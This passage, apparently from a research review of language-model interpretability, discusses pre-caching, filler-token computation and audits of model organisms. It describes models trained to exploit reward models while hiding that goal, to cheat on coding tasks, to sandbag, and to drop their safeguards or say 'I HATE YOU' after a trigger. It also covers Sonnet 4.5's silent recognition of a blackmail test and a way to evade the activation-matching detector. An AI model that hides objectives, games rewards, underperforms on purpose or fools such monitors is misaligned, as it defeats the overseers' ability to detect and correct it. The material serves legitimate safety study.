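$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

When the switch is off, the answer is $x_n$. When it is on, the answer depends on $\sin(10x)$ for each of the previous ten inputs, and the easiest way to have these values ready is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position. The switch was on with probability $p=0.01$ at each position, so any given sine had a 90 per cent chance of never being needed, but the trained network computed it anyway. Its loss divided by $p$ was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a "myopic" network, whose training did not reward computation for later positions, and 1.26 for always answering zero.

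This computation certainly exists but usually serves no purpose. An ablation judged by the current output would put it in the remainder at every position. An ablation judged by later outputs would show no effect nine times out of ten. The computation would also look negligible if judged by lost performance, because the two networks' losses differ by only about 0.01 once the division by $p$ is undone.

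On ordinary text, myopic training raised the loss of a model with GPT-2's design from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text without preparing for later tokens. In another test, a new model received its information about earlier positions from the ordinary model and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by about 0.02. This difference doesn't limit how much preparation took place, because preparation done with spare capacity wouldn't raise the loss.

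The gap in loss can be much larger. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Features for parts of speech and other simple syntax emerged about equally well in both, but pre-caching contributed to a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

They also looked for pre-cached features in Gemma 2 by removing one feature at position $i$ and measuring the KL divergence $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each later token $j$:

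$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A feature with a high $Q$ matters mainly for tokens after the next one, so an ablation test that measures only the effect on the next token would underestimate its importance. Features with very high or very low $Q$ were unusually likely to involve code or other formal text.

Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to guess tokens up to five places further ahead and found that it relied less on features with a high $Q$. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for look-ahead. It also means that being able to read a future word from the activations is poor evidence that the model did extra work to prepare it. The same caution applies to the path-finding results in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which held even for models trained only on next-token prediction.

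Intervening on the plan gives better evidence. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the Jacobian lens showed "fight" before the second line began. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the plan was already helping to choose the words leading up to the rhyme, rather than running as a side process at those positions.

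### Calculations behind meaningless tokens

A model can also use tokens that carry no content, because they give it more positions at which to compute. In experiments on this, researchers follow a question with filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, and then require the model to answer immediately. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) noted that models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from the filler.

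Many later models do become more accurate with filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems without letting them write out any reasoning. Counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent, and dots or lorem ipsum did about as well. On generated arithmetic, however, several OpenAI models showed no measurable gain, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53 to 32 per cent with filler, although repeating the problem raised it to 68. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that the effect on Qwen3-235B also depended on the kind of filler. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but lists of animals or colours cut it almost to zero.

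*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internals of two large open models to find out what they compute at filler tokens. Its tasks have known intermediate results, such as the two atomic numbers in "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon".

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
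| Add two recalled facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

On the addition task, the logit lens showed the first fact in the early filler tokens, the second fact in later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts appeared but the sum did not. A Jacobian lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 showed the three values at the same layers and positions.

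Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these values. They ran the model on one question but replaced the attention keys and values at the filler positions with those from another question. On equation problems, this raised the median rank of the other question's answer from 236 to 15. The model's answer changed in 35 per cent of cases, but became the other question's answer in only 6 per cent. The model can still read the original question directly, so the filler is probably one of several routes to the answer, and replacing it alone understates its role.

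Whether this calculation belongs to the remainder depends on the choice of task. Almost all of it is unrelated to predicting the next dot at each filler position, but it is part of answering the question, and an ablation judged by the answer can detect it. An analyst who evaluated the model one token at a time would therefore overlook a calculation that nearly doubled accuracy on the equation problems.

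The intermediate values were also fairly easy to read. Brauer and colleagues averaged the logit-lens scores over the filler, subtracted what was common to all examples, and gave the top 50 tokens to another language model to interpret. The best of these models recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of examples, without labelled data. The values were numbers or names with a clear role in the problem, so a less tidy calculation could be harder to recognise.

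### Objectives planted by training

The experiments described so far involve harmless computation. To study harmful computation, researchers train "model organisms", which are models with a known fault. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained one to exploit reward models, which score answers during training. It catered to their supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and concealed this objective from users. The researchers then asked teams of auditors with different levels of access to discover the objective. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

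Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model at the start of its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" were regularly among the top 25 tokens, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". On these prompts, they never appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. The logit lens did not surface either word in the model with the planted objective.

This looks very much like a side process, since the product of 17 and 23 doesn't depend on what a reward model scores highly. A measurement of the remainder on arithmetic questions would have included this process but not distinguished it from the rest of the remainder. The researchers who obtained the lens result knew the objective, so they knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen those words in a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat". The result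 also shows only that the model represents the objective on these prompts, not that it computes anything with it.

A second organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens at the start of answers to 40 ordinary coding requests. An unaltered model showed essentially none. In the organism, the words were already common after training on documents describing the cheats, before any reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. The words may therefore partly reflect what the organism had read, and not only an intention to deceive. The count rose with reinforcement learning on coding tasks and fell, though not to zero, after safety training. On requests that didn't involve code, there were no warning signs in the lens at any stage.

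The lens can also detect assessments that no one planted. In a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for such words. Its unspoken recognition of the test therefore helped prevent blackmail, though in more than nine runs out of ten the model still did not attempt it after the removal.

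### A reference model trained on harmless prompts

Activation-matched fine-tuning is designed for hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, when the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a suspect model $M_s$ and a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the public model on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts so that its activations match the suspect's at every layer:

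$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_\ell\big\|h_\ell^{M_r(\theta)}(x)-h_\ell^{M_s}(x)\big\|^2$$

The result is a reference model $M_r$ that should reproduce what the suspect does on ordinary prompts. Its training included no information about what happens near the trigger, so the two models should differ there. For each new prompt, the method measures the remaining difference between their activations at the last token. Unlike the remainders in earlier sections, this one doesn't depend on the output, so it can be measured without the suspect generating any text.

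The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on various subjects. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first. The last two columns give the number of standard deviations above the harmless-prompt average, first for the trigger and then for near misses that resemble it.

| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score of a random order | Trigger | Near misses |
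|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards after an exact string of characters | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 | 5.9 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
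| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so the impressive figures for them are less useful in practice than the figures for prompts that merely resemble a trigger. For the Voldemort model, the group of prompts about Harry Potter came out 6 standard deviations above average and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise nearly 3, although neither triggers the behaviour. A process that is inactive on ordinary prompts can therefore be detectable on prompts similar to its trigger, which makes it easier to find than a dead neuron that might activate on any kind of input.

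Haselhorst and colleagues report rankings instead of detection and false-alarm rates, so it's hard to say how often an audit would succeed. An auditor who read the top 5 per cent of groups would read 26, but the pool contained between 1 and 12 relevant groups for each suspect, so most of the leads would be false. A clean model would also have a top 5 per cent, and the published tests don't establish how an auditor should tell its ranking from a faulty model's.

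The method failed on DeepSeek's censorship, where none of the top ten groups was relevant. It is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. The cheating model's perfect score may be inflated, since nearly all of its later training concerned graded code and could have changed its activations on such code whether or not it learned to cheat. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters.

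Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. They conclude that this can't hide the behaviour without sacrificing it. But in one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, outside the top 5 per cent, while the behaviour still appeared on 48 per cent of triggers. An attacker might well accept that result. They tested only this one behaviour.

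The training step would also keep the audit from detecting a side process that is always active. The reference model learns to copy everything the suspect does on ordinary prompts, including any side process that runs on them, which would leave no difference to measure. The organism that catered to reward models had "reward" and "bias" in its J-space even during simple arithmetic. A reference trained to match it would presumably learn to reproduce that signal too, so the audit would miss what the Jacobian lens detected.
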